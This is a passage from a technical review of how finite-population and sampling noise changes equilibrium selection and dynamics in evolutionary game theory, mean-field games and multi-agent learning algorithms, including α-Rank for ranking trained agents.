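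In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, turned this into a method of counting mistakes. Sandholm illustrates the method with the Stag Hunt in a survey that has the same title as Foster and Young's paper. Hunting hare earns an agent 2 whatever its partner does, while hunting stag earns 3 if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. Stag is therefore the better choice only if more than two-thirds of the population hunts it. If all the agents start by hunting stag, just over a third have to choose hare by mistake before hare becomes the better choice. If they all start by hunting hare, about two-thirds have to choose stag by mistake before stag does. If mistakes have probability ε, these transitions have probabilities of order ε^(N/3) and ε^(2N/3) in a population of N agents. As ε shrinks, the population ends up hunting hare nearly all the time, although everyone would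 earn more if they all hunted stag. With 100 agents that choose at random a tenth of the time, Sandholm found nearly all the long-run probability on states with at least 88 hare hunters.

Which stable state prevails can depend on what kind of mistakes agents make. Sandholm changed the stag payoff to 7x², where x is the share of the population hunting stag. Hare still had the slightly larger basin, and it still prevailed when agents made mistakes equally often regardless of how much payoff they lost. Under the logit rule, which makes mistakes rarer the more payoff they lose, a population of 100 spent virtually all its time with everyone hunting stag. How hard it is to leave a stable state depends on how strongly agents' incentives favor returning at each point along the way, as well as on how far the population must move.

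*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) points out that logit learning in a coordination game can be equivalent to the dynamics of a magnet, so the tanh rule is a logit rule. To predict the long-run behaviour of agents that follow such a rule, as some language models approximately do, one therefore needs to know their error rates at every majority size between the two states, as well as which basin is larger.

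As the noise vanishes, the order in which the limits in N and ε are taken also matters. Sandholm's example, based on work by Binmore and Samuelson, is a game in which agents earn more by differing from their partners. They copy successful agents and occasionally switch at random, at a rate set by ε. The mean-field equation has one stable state, with close to two-thirds of the population on option 1. At ε = 0.1, 100 agents stay around that mixture. At ε = 10⁻⁷, they spend 83 percent of their time unanimously on option 1, even though the mean-field equation predicts movement away from that state. The population rarely reaches unanimity by chance, but it can leave only through a random switch, which is even rarer.

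If N goes to infinity before ε goes to zero, the long-run prediction is the mixture. If ε goes to zero first, the prediction is unanimity, however large N then becomes. Unanimity here resembles the ants' noise-induced states, but because the population is pulled back toward the mixture, random switching has to be exponentially rare in N, not just rarer than 1/N. Sandholm thinks the large-population limit is usually the relevant one in economics, where mistakes are not that rare. He proved that both orders give the same prediction for two-option games in which agents choose the better option apart from occasional errors.

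### Can a switch come soon enough to matter?

A long-run prediction is of little use if the population takes too long to reach the predicted state. In the biased example above, 1,000 agents that start with a majority for B need more than a billion revisions each to move to A. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines behaviour in large populations where anyone can meet anyone.

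Ellison's own remedy was local interaction. If the Stag Hunt players are on a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours, an agent with one neighbour of each type expects 2 from hare and 1.5 from stag, so it chooses hare. Two adjacent agents who hunt hare by mistake therefore reinforce each other, and their neighbours soon join them. Leaving the stag state takes only these two hare hunters, compared with 34 at once in a fully mixed population of 100. A longer ring has more places for the change to start, much as one patch of sea can start a bloom in Olla's plankton model. A change from hare to stag does not spread this way, because a single hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make hare the better choice.

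The barrier can also be small without any local structure. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, showed that a fully mixed population can reach the selected equilibrium quickly if the noise is fairly small but not extremely small. Under the tanh rule, if the bias at an even split rises from 50.5 to 52 percent, the majority for B is still stable in the mean-field equation. But the barrier falls to about 0.004, and the wait for 1,000 agents falls from over a billion revisions per agent to roughly 2,000. Above about 52.8 percent, the B state is no longer stable, and a population of any size leaves it quickly.

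Economists often require more than a tolerable wait at one population size. Fudenberg, Imhof and Ellison (2019), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, call convergence fast if the time to reach the selected state stays bounded as N goes to infinity, while the time to leave it does not. A fully mixed population can meet this standard only if there is no barrier to leaving the competing state, in which case the mean-field equation already predicts the change. Arieli and Young's *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* cites such a result, in which agents respond to small random samples of others' choices and the averaged equations themselves converge in bounded time. Chance can quickly overturn a locally stable state in an arbitrarily large population only if agents interact locally. In a population of moderate size, a low barrier can also make a quick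 change possible.

### Games in which agents plan ahead

The agents discussed so far react to the current state of the population. In a mean-field game, each agent plans ahead to minimise a cost that depends on what the rest of the population will do. An equilibrium is a forecast of the population's behaviour that comes true if every agent responds optimally to it. An infinite population may have several equilibria, and the finite game can select among them.

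In *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game* (2018), Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom analysed a game in which players start at position 0 and steer while subject to random shocks. Players are penalised for effort, for straying from 0 during the game, and for their final distance from a target on the same side of 0 as the population's average. The mean-field game has three equilibria, in which the average moves right, moves left or stays at 0. Staying at 0 gives a typical player the smallest total penalty. Yet as the number of players grows, the equilibria of the finite game converge to a random choice between the right and left equilibria, each with probability 1/2.

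The players' independent shocks do not cancel exactly. They leave a disturbance of order 1/√N in the average, which acts like a single shock common to all players and pushes the population away from 0. The disturbance vanishes as N grows, but it still determines which equilibrium the population reaches. If the players start far enough to one side, only one equilibrium remains.

A large population does not find the equilibrium that is best for its players here. Noise eliminates the unstable equilibrium, such as an even split when β is above 1. Hajek and Livesay (2019), in *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, studied a two-state game of following the crowd that has one equilibrium for every finite N but several in the mean-field limit. Their evidence supports the conjecture that the finite game approaches only equilibria that are stable when players repeatedly adjust their plans to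 one another. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) proves that the finite equilibria of another two-state game converge to a single solution. This selection adds to the mean-field analysis without contradicting its predictions of stability.

Noise does favour the lowest-cost outcome in some games. *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games* (2020) studies games whose equilibria come from minimising a single cost function for the whole population. In these games, a common shock selects the minimisers as it shrinks to zero. That function generally differs from an individual player's cost, so the result is compatible with Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's.

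No general rule covers all these cases. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) constructs some finite games that themselves have several equilibria, and others whose equilibria approach an equal split of the population between two positions, even though that split is not an equilibrium of the mean-field game. *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) still calls the question of which mean-field equilibria are informative about the finite game "largely open".

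## How do finite populations change evolutionary game dynamics?

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread when individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring or attract more imitators. In some games, the barrier to leaving a stable state is so low that a few chance events can push a small population over it.

### The replicator equation and the Moran process

The mean-field description of an evolutionary game is the replicator equation. The share xᵢ of the population playing strategy i grows if its payoff πᵢ exceeds the population average π̄, and shrinks otherwise:

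dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

With two strategies, let A earn a against A and b against B, and let B earn c against A and d against B. If x is the share playing A, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d]

In a coordination game, the best reply to each strategy is the same strategy, so a > c and d > b. A population of only A players and a population of only B players are then both stable, and an unstable fixed point separates them at

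x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

A few A players in a population of B players die out unless their share exceeds x*.

The usual finite counterpart is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran devised for genetics. At each step, one of N individuals reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random individual. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 the game has no effect, and the individuals behave like the copying agents described earlier. Without mutation, the population always ends up all A or all B.

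The probability that a single A player's strategy takes over is called its fixation probability, ρ. Let γᵢ be the fitness of a B player divided by that of an A player when there are i A players. This is also the chance of losing an A player relative to the chance of gaining one. If φᵢ is the probability that A takes over from that state, then

φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = γᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁)

Adding up these differences, with φ₀ = 0 and φ_N = 1, gives

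ρ = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_(N−1))

If both strategies are equally fit, every γ is 1 and ρ = 1/N. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues therefore say in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004) that selection favours A replacing B if ρ is greater than 1/N.

### The one-third law

Their main example is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. Always-defect competes with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. In total, tit-for-tat earns 30 against itself and 9 against always-defect, while always-defect earns 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against itself. This is a coordination game, and tit-for-tat spreads only if its share of the population exceeds x* = 1/17, or about 6 percent.

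If one tit-for-tat player joins 19 defectors, its share is 5 percent, so the replicator equation predicts that it will disappear. It earns 9, while the defectors average 10.2. Two tit-for-tat players would also earn less than the defectors, but three would earn more. With w = 0.01, the formula gives a fixation probability of 6.6 percent, compared with 5 percent for a neutral newcomer. Selection favours tit-for-tat despite its initial disadvantage because chance often increases its numbers from one to three, and its advantage then grows.

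For weak selection and a large population, Nowak and colleagues proved that ρ exceeds 1/N if x* is below one-third. The one-third comes from the sum in the formula. When w is small, γᵢ is about 1 minus w times A's payoff advantage when there are i A players. That advantage enters N − i of the products, so the early stages, when A is rare, have the most weight. Averaging the share i/N with these weights gives one-third. Since A's advantage is linear in its share, A is favoured if it earns more than B when it makes up a third of the population. At that share, tit-for-tat earns 16 and always-defect earns 11.3.

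The test for which strategy prevails in the long run is less strict. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain that if x* is below one-half, A takes over a population of B players more often than B takes over a population of A players. If x* lies between one-third and one-half, A prevails in the long run even though each strategy is less likely than a neutral newcomer to take over when it invades.

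The one-third law needs selection to be weak relative to population size, with Nw well below 1. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* stresses that one has to take the limit of weak selection before the limit of large N, and suggests that a similar rule may not hold if the population size fluctuates. Keeping w at 0.01 and increasing N in the tit-for-tat example gives approximately:

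| Population size | Chance that one tit-for-tat player takes over | Compared with a neutral newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.6 percent | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 | 0.5 percent | 5 times |
| 10,000 | 0.01 percent | about the same |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ times |

To take over, tit-for-tat has to cross a barrier of only about 0.00027 per individual, so the barrier hardly matters until the population reaches thousands. A takeover is therefore an escape from a metastable state, and most attempts fail even where selection favours tit-for-tat.

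Very small populations also differ because an individual does not play against itself, which has little to do with noise. In a population of two, all that matters is earning more than the other player. Nowak and colleagues calculate that tit-for-tat needs a population of at least four in this example. In another of their examples, B does better than A against every opponent, yet in populations of 17 or fewer, selection protects only A from replacement.

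### The update rule decides the limiting equation

The Moran process requires information about everyone's fitness. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, compared it with a local rule in which one individual looks at another drawn at random and adopts its strategy with probability

½[1 + w(π_other − π_own)]

(They also divide the payoff difference by its largest possible value, which here is part of w.) As N grows, the local rule leads to the replicator equation. The Moran process instead leads to the adjusted replicator equation, which divides the rate of change by the average fitness:

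dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)/(Γ + π̄), with Γ = (1 − w)/w

In a single population, this changes only the speed of evolution. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation (2010)* confirms that the fixed points and their local stability stay the same even with mutation.

With two interacting populations, the choice of rule can change the outcome. In matching pennies, one population gains when the two choices match and the other gains when they differ, so each keeps adjusting to the other. Under the replicator equation, the populations circle the even mixture forever at a constant distance. The adjusted equation makes the population with the lower average payoff change faster, so both populations spiral toward the even mixture instead.

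Noise pushes both systems outwards because a random step along a curved orbit ends slightly outside it, while steps directly inwards and outwards cancel on average. Under the local rule, nothing opposes this push, so populations of any finite size spiral outwards until some strategies disappear. Traulsen and colleagues found that under the Moran process, populations spiral outwards below a critical size and inwards above it. This critical size falls as selection becomes stronger.

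*Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts (2007)* examines two intermediate rules. One is a linear version of the Moran process. The other, the Fermi rule, replaces the straight line in the local rule with an S-shaped curve. Both leave the circles neutral in the infinite-population limit, so neither has an inward pull to counteract the noise. Whether mean-field theory predicts stable coexistence can thus depend on a detail of how individuals compare payoffs.

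### Rock-paper-scissors and the critical size

Noise can also oppose an inward pull in a single population. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −s. The replicator equation predicts that the three strategies' shares will settle at one third each if s < 1, cycle around that point if s = 1, and move towards states where at least one strategy is extinct if s > 1.

Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, measured the distance from the even mixture with H = −xyz, where x, y and z are the three shares. H is lowest at the even mixture and rises to zero when any strategy disappears. They calculated its average change in one step, counting every possible mixture equally. For the local rule and large N, this is

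⟨ΔH⟩ = 1/(20N²) − w(1 − s)/(420N)

The positive term comes from noise and the negative one from the inward pull. They cancel at the critical population size

N_c = 21/[w(1 − s)]

For w = 0.45 and s = 0.8, the critical population size N_c is about 233. In the linear Moran process, the pull is half as strong and the critical size is 2 + 42/[w(1 − s)], or about 469. Populations below the critical size drift on average towards losing a strategy, even though the deterministic equation predicts that all three persist.

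A pull back toward the even mixture after small disturbances exists at every population size, so Claussen and Traulsen go too far in describing that mixture as unstable below N_c. Noise also raises H at the even mixture however large the population is, because H is at its minimum there. N_c is calculated from averages over all mixtures, many of them far from the even one.

In the linear noise approximation, small disturbances under the local rule decay at a rate w(1 − s)/6 and rotate at a frequency w(1 + s)/(2√3). With the values above, these are 0.015 and 0.23, so the population has large, weakly damped quasi-cycles. Each share has a variance of 2/[3w(1 − s)N] around its mean of one-third. At N_c this gives a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, whatever w and s are. Swings that large soon eliminate a strategy, and without mutation it cannot return. For 10,000 individuals with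 the same w and s, the standard deviation is under 3 percentage points and coexistence lasts far longer. Coexistence therefore breaks down gradually as the population gets smaller and fluctuations grow, even though the average drift changes sign at a definite size.

Claussen and Traulsen found that the critical population size can be as low as 20 under strong selection, for payoffs that biologists estimated from three competing mating strategies in lizards. Experiments with well-mixed *E. coli* suggest payoffs for which coexistence is unstable even in the deterministic equation, so a larger population would not stabilize it.

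### Cycles of cooperation and defection

If mutation keeps reintroducing strategies, no strategy takes over permanently. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, added always-cooperate to a game between tit-for-tat and always-defect. Always-defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who switches away from it while everyone else keeps to it does worse. Yet finite populations cycled from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to always-cooperate and back to always-defect. In the long run, they could spend nearly all their time playing tit-for-tat.

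This can happen with the payoffs above. Suppose mutations are equally likely to produce any strategy and rare enough that each mutant takes over or disappears before the next arrives. With 1,000 individuals and w = 0.01, tit-for-tat takes over from always-defect about five times as often as a neutral strategy would. Always-cooperate earns the same as tit-for-tat when the two meet, so it replaces tit-for-tat only at the neutral rate. Always-defect then replaces always-cooperate about 134 times as often as a neutral strategy would. At these rates, the population spends about 82 percent of its time in the long run playing tit-for-tat, 17 percent playing always-defect and less than 1 percent playing always-cooperate.

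Tit-for-tat is the most common strategy because the population is slow to leave it. In a population of 20,000 with the same w, tit-for-tat would rarely replace always-defect, and most individuals would defect most of the time. The result therefore holds only if selection is weak enough for the population's size.

The outcome also depends on which strategies mutation produces. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found less cooperation under plausible alternatives to the assumption that all mutations are equally likely. In the example with 1,000 individuals, if always-defect players produced tit-for-tat mutants a tenth as often, the population would spend about 33 percent of the time playing tit-for-tat, down from 82 percent.

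Traulsen and Hauert describe a case in which a population's slow departure from one state matters even under strong selection. Players can contribute to a common pool, free ride by sharing the proceeds without contributing, or stay out for a small fixed income. Contributors lose to free riders, free riders lose to those who stay out, and contributors can then return. With rare mutations, the population spends a quarter of its time contributing, a quarter free riding and half staying out. If some players can also contribute and fine free riders, a population of N individuals consists of these punishers for (N + 2)/(N + 8) of the time, or 94 percent when N is 100. Only ordinary contributors can replace punishers, and only by drift, because both earn the same when nobody free rides. If nobody can stay out, free riding prevails and punishment never becomes established.

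### When noise favours producers of a public good

The models above keep the population size fixed, but cooperation can let more individuals survive. In *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016) studied producers of a substance that helps everyone reproduce. Making the substance slightly lowers a producer's birth rate. In the mean-field equations, non-producers therefore always take over, so a population of producers is unstable. But a population of only producers is larger than one of only non-producers.

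If production carries no fitness penalty, neither type has an advantage under the mean-field equations, and each type's chance of taking over equals its initial share of the population. Suppose a population contains 200 individuals when all are producers and 100 when none are. One producer then has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over from non-producers, but one non-producer has only a 1 in 200 chance of taking over from producers because it starts as a smaller share of a larger population.

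Noise has this effect in mixed populations too. Random births and deaths push the total away from the level that the environment can support, and as crowding brings it back, the mixture shifts slightly towards producers on average. If production reduces the birth rate by a small fraction ε, the average pull works the other way. Writing N_x and N_y for the population sizes with only producers and only non-producers, one can put Constable and colleagues' condition for producers to be the better invaders as

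ε < ln(N_x/N_y)/N_y

Producers can tolerate a reduction of about 0.7 percent in their birth rate with 200 and 100 individuals, but only 0.007 percent with 20,000 and 10,000. Chance fluctuations overturn the mean-field prediction about which type wins only when the deterministic disadvantage is of order 1/N.

The reversal also depends on the starting numbers of each type. Constable and colleagues find it when they compare a single invader of each type entering an established population of the other. It disappears if both types start in equal numbers, and the one with the higher birth rate is then more likely to take over.

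Dividing the population into patches makes the effect stronger. Producer patches resist invasion better and send out more migrants because they are more crowded. If individuals rarely move and the public good does not spread between patches, the highest cost at which producers still have the advantage doubles to 1.4 percent, for producer patches of 200 individuals and non-producer patches of 100. This limit doesn't fall as the number of patches grows. On a grid of 10,000 patches with a cost of 2 percent, producers gained ground in the stochastic simulation but died out in the deterministic one. As in the plankton models, noise within small patches changes the behaviour of an arbitrarily large population. If individuals or the public good move too freely, the patches act as one large population and producers lose the advantage.

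Constable and colleagues applied the model to yeast that produces invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell. They concluded that well-mixed cultures are far too large for the reversal to happen, but that it could plausibly happen on a surface. In an earlier experiment on agar plates, non-producers that started as 1 percent of the yeast became undetectable after about 800 generations. This result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that noise was the cause, because producers on a surface also benefit from living next to other producers.

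### Ranking learning agents with a finite population

Researchers have also used finite populations to evaluate AI systems. In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) treated trained agents, such as versions of the Go program AlphaGo, as strategies in a larger game, with the agents' results against one another as payoffs. Agents can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a single skill score may be misleading. A Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by switching strategies alone, is generally hard to compute, and a game may have several.

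α-Rank gives each player's role in the game its own imaginary population of N individuals. Mutation is so rare that each population nearly always plays a single strategy. When a mutant appears, individuals imitate one another by the Fermi rule, with a selection strength α. If the mutant earns Δ more than the resident, its chance of taking over is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−NαΔ))

For N = 50, α = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the mutant has a 9.6 percent chance of taking over, compared with 2 percent for a neutral mutant and 0.07 percent for one that earns 1 less. The method calculates these probabilities for every possible switch by one population, then ranks each combination of strategies by the share of time that the populations spend in it. With two strategies and these values, a population would spend about 134 times as long on the better strategy as on the other. In rock-paper-scissors, it would spend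 a third of its time on each strategy.

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested the method on AlphaGo, AlphaZero, simulated soccer and poker. Later work mainly addresses practical limits. Five roles with ten candidate agents each give 100,000 combinations, and *αᵅ-Rank (2019)* uses stochastic optimisation to handle larger problems. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information (2019)* deals with payoffs estimated from a limited number of games. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics (2025)* extends the approach to joint policies.

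The assumption of rare mutation removes lasting mixtures from the model. Traulsen and Hauert require a mutation rate well below 1/N², which is 1 in 10,000 for a population of N = 100. Even that rate is too high if two strategies do better when both are present, because the time until one takes over grows exponentially with N. α-Rank avoids this problem by leaving out competition that depends on the mixture within a population. In its single-population version, an individual's fitness is its payoff against the rival strategy.

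That simplification can change the ranking. With tit-for-tat and always-defect, the single-population version compares 9 with 14 and ranks always-defect first. It leaves out the 30 that tit-for-tat players earn from one another, the payoff that allowed them to spread in the Moran process. The two-population version ranks tit-for-tat first, since an individual loses 16 by leaving mutual tit-for-tat and only 1 by leaving mutual defection.

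Strong selection makes α-Rank sensitive to small payoff differences. As α goes to infinity, populations never switch to a worse strategy, and the direction of each switch depends only on which payoff is higher. The ranking then follows what Omidshafiei and colleagues call Markov–Conley chains, which are groups of strategy combinations that the populations can leave only through a switch that lowers the switching individual's payoff. With N = 50 and two strategies, a payoff advantage of 0.01 gives the better strategy about 5 percent more time than the other at α = 0.1, but about 10²¹ times as much at α = 100. At high α, a small error in an estimated payoff can therefore reverse a ranking.

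α-Rank's ranking is also a long-run average, as in stochastic stability, and when mutations are extremely rare, a population can take arbitrarily long to approach that average. α-Rank can therefore compare agents by their results against one another, but it does not predict how long a real population of learning agents will keep a strategy, or whether it will settle into a mixture of strategies.

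## Do learning algorithms show the same effects?

In α-Rank's imaginary populations, strategies spread because individuals imitate one another. In most learning algorithms, a fixed set of agents, sometimes only two, plays repeatedly, and each agent adjusts its own strategy to what it observes. The outcome is still random because each agent sees only a limited sample of what the others do.

### Where noise enters learning

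Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, studied two players who repeat the same game many times. Each player keeps a score for every action and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Γ × score), where the sensitivity Γ sets how strongly the player favours high scores. After every B rounds, both players update their scores:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + average payoff the action would have earned in those B rounds

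The batch size B (Galla's N) is the number of opponent's moves a player observes between updates, and λ is the rate of memory loss.

With infinitely large batches, the average payoff equals its expected value and learning is deterministic. For small Γ, learning then follows the replicator equation for two populations, plus a memory-loss term that pulls the players back towards choosing at random. In a finite batch, how often the opponent plays each move rarely matches its probabilities exactly. The resulting errors are of order 1/√B, and Galla treated them with the kind of expansion van Kampen used for populations.

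Many algorithms update after every observation instead of waiting for a batch. In Q-learning, for example, an agent estimates the reward from each action and moves that estimate a fraction a, the learning rate, of the way towards each new result. If the results vary independently around a fixed average, the variance of the estimate is a/(2 − a) times the variance of a single result. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is therefore about as noisy as an average over 19 observations. Halving a small learning rate reduces the noise about as much as doubling the batch size.

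Exploration also adds noise. An agent that sometimes tries actions at random is harder for others to predict, and a basic Q-learner updates its estimate for an action only when it chooses that action.

### Two learners that fluctuate like thousands of individuals

Batch size and learning rate together determine the size of the fluctuations, as population size does in ecology. If Γ and λ in Galla's model both fall by a factor of ten, the players follow nearly the same deterministic path but need ten times as many updates, so they observe ten times as many batches. The variance of their fluctuations falls roughly tenfold, as it would if each batch were ten times as large.

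*Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011) compares two learners with two evolving populations in the Hawk–Dove game, where members of each population play against the other population. Two hawks fight and each loses ½, two doves share a prize and each gains ½, and a hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize of 1. Matching the noise terms in the equations for the two systems shows that two learners fluctuate like two populations of 16B/Γ individuals each. The factor of 16 is specific to this game and its rules of imitation. In one simulation, B was 5 and Γ was 0.01, so the two learners were as noisy as two populations of 8,000 each.

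A pair of agents can thus follow a deterministic equation closely if they learn slowly, and depart from it widely if they learn fast.

### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

In Galla's main example, a win earns 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie earns nothing. Choosing each action a third of the time is a fixed point. In each update, a small deviation from it rotates and is multiplied by

√[(1 − λ)² + Γ²/3]

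The fixed point is stable if this factor is below 1. For Γ = 0.1, that requires λ to be above about 0.0017.

Galla set λ to 0.01, well inside the stable range. Learners with infinite batches spiralled in to the fixed point and stayed there, while those with batches of 10 kept cycling between rock, paper and scissors. These are quasi-cycles, sustained by sampling errors instead of births and deaths, and their spectrum matched Galla's formula even for small batches.

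The damping explains why the cycles are so visible. A deviation goes round once in about 108 updates and still has 40 percent of its size at the end, so errors from many batches add up. For small fluctuations, Galla's equations give the probability of playing rock a variance of

2Γ² / (27B[λ(2 − λ) − Γ²/3])

With a batch size of B = 10, a single batch typically shifts this probability by 0.9 percentage points, but the shifts accumulate to a standard deviation of about 6.7 points around the average of 33%. Reducing that standard deviation to 1 point would require a batch size of about 450.

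*Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) reports similar cycles in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where two players choose among always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat. With Γ = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and batches of 10, single runs kept oscillating between cooperation and defection, but the average of 100 runs followed the deterministic solution, as in McKane and Newman's predator-prey model.

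On average the players stayed near tit-for-tat, although always-defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium. This is mainly because of memory loss, not noise. Deterministic learners without memory loss end up defecting, but moderate memory loss creates another stable fixed point near the cooperative strategies. Memory loss keeps those strategies in use, as mutation does in the evolutionary version, and noise then drives cycles around the new fixed point.

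### What discrete time steps do without noise

Smooth equations such as the replicator equation assume that strategies change continuously, but learners change theirs in jumps. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture is stable under the smooth equation for any positive rate of memory loss. But a jump along a tangent to a circle ends slightly outside the circle. Memory loss has to compensate for this, so its rate λ must exceed a threshold, which is close to Γ²/6 when Γ is small.

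At Γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, two learners who know each other's probabilities exactly will therefore spiral away from a point that is stable in the smooth equation, even though their learning involves no randomness.

Noise and the time steps both have an effect when λ = 0. Galla found that learners in this case drifted towards the edges, where each player nearly always plays one action, and that they drifted faster with small batches. Noise causes most of the drift near the even mixture. The time steps cause most of it once the typical deviation exceeds about 0.47/√B, which is 15 percentage points for batches of 10.

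Increasing the batch size B while keeping Γ and λ fixed distinguishes cycles driven by noise from a spiral caused by the time steps. The cycles shrink as 1/√B, but the spiral remains. Reducing Γ and λ together does not distinguish them because it weakens both. The number of agents can also be varied, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) takes the step size to zero and the number of agents to infinity as two separate limits.

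Some behaviour that looks like an effect of noise also occurs without it. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) reports temporary cooperation, long-lived states and oscillations in a deterministic model of Q-learners, so seeing them in a simulation is not evidence that chance caused them.

### An algorithm designed to converge

Quasi-cycles also appear in Fredrik Dahl's lagging-anchor algorithm, which is meant to stop cycling. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. If each player only shifts their probabilities in whichever direction raises their expected payoff, their strategies circle around this point or spiral away from it. Dahl's algorithm also pulls each player's current strategy toward an anchor, a slowly moving average of that player's past strategies. With full information and suitable settings,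 the players converge to the equilibrium.

In *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011) studied players who have to estimate each other's probabilities from observed moves. Each player keeps a running estimate and moves it a fraction φ of the way towards the opponent's latest move. At φ = 0.5 the deterministic version converges, but the simulated players kept cycling. Their equations imply that a cycle lasts roughly 620 rounds and that each player's probability of heads has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

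A smaller φ averages over more moves and so gives a less noisy estimate. But at φ = 0.05, with the other settings unchanged, the deterministic version no longer converges, because each player responds to a strategy that the opponent no longer uses. Batches avoid this delay by holding both strategies fixed while the players observe, but they require more games per update. Sanders and colleagues found that batches of 10 games reduced the noise and brought the simulations closer to their theory.

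Noise also changed the average payoffs. Deterministic players who converge to the equilibrium of matching pennies both earn zero on average. With noise, a player whose learning rate differed from the opponent's could make a steady profit. This is possible because the expected payoff depends on the product of the two players' deviations from one half, which need not average to zero even if each deviation does. The deterministic equations are therefore wrong about the average payoff as well as about single runs, though the error shrinks as the batch size grows.

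### How long learners stay near a fixed point

Realpe-Gomez and colleagues measured how long rock-paper-scissors players take to move a fixed distance from the even mixture. At the threshold of λ = 0.00167, where small deviations neither grow nor shrink, this time was almost exactly proportional to batch size. It grew more slowly than batch size below the threshold and faster above it. Their theory predicts that the time grows exponentially with batch size when the fixed point is stable.

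That growth is steep under the linear noise approximation. At λ = 0.01, the exponential factor for reaching the distance used is about 2 for batches of 10, 1,700 for batches of 100 and 10³² for batches of 1,000. The deterministic pull brings the players back, so reaching that distance does not mean they leave permanently.

A more lasting change requires a second stable state. Noise could help learners reach it, just as it carries a population out of a metastable state. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn whose conclusion is its title, *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. If fluctuations promote cooperation by moving learners out of a stable state of defection and into a cooperative one, halving a small learning rate should roughly square the time this takes. Agents that learn fast could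 then start cooperating during a short experiment, while slow learners keep defecting throughout one of the same length.

### Instability that averaging hides

In a single evolving population, the Hawk–Dove game has a stable mixture of half hawks and half doves. For two learners who don't forget, playing hawk half the time is unstable, because any difference between them grows until one nearly always plays hawk and the other dove. In the deterministic equations, two learners who start out identical stay identical, so they settle at one half. In simulations, sampling errors make them differ, and which one becomes the hawk is random.

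Making batches 100 times larger less than doubles the time the two probabilities take to separate. With Γ = 0.01, the formula of Realpe-Gomez and colleagues gives about 1,270 updates for them to drift 14 percentage points apart with batches of 5, and about 2,190 with batches of 500. If memory loss exceeds Γ/4, the even mixture is stable and the players only fluctuate around it.

The same researchers also simulated ten players on a network, each connected to three others. A player does best by contributing only when no neighbour does. An equation for the average player, which assumes that all ten have the same strategy, has a stable fixed point for every rate of memory loss. When the players' strategies can differ, the fixed point is unstable unless memory loss is at least about 1.3 times Γ. Learners with no memory loss and batches of 10 followed the averaged equation at first, then split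 into contributors and free riders.

The deterministic equations for ten separate players gave the same split when the researchers made the starting strategies differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. The fixed point was therefore already unstable to differences between agents, and noise only started the split. The averaged equation leaves out those differences, so noise would seem to have overturned a prediction of stability to anyone who knew only that equation.

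Realpe-Gomez and colleagues concluded from their examples that players settle on pure strategies, each always choosing the same action, only if the deterministic equations also lead to pure strategies. In evolving populations without mutation, by contrast, chance alone can permanently eliminate a strategy.

### When noise hardly matters

In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) give the main evidence against a large role for noise. They classified how a broad family of learning rules behaves in games with two players and two actions. Their analysis is deterministic, but they also simulated learners that updated after every round, the noisiest case. They found that noise only blurred the deterministic results, and described deterministic and stochastic learning as "largely similar".

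That description applies to a few example runs of one game, and the researchers say they did not study noise systematically. Still, there are good reasons to expect the same result in many games. In their example, each player ends up close to always choosing the same action. There is no sampling error when an opponent always makes the same move, so the noise fades as the players approach this state. In coordination games, a lucky fluctuation could lead the players to the better of two equilibria, but only early on.

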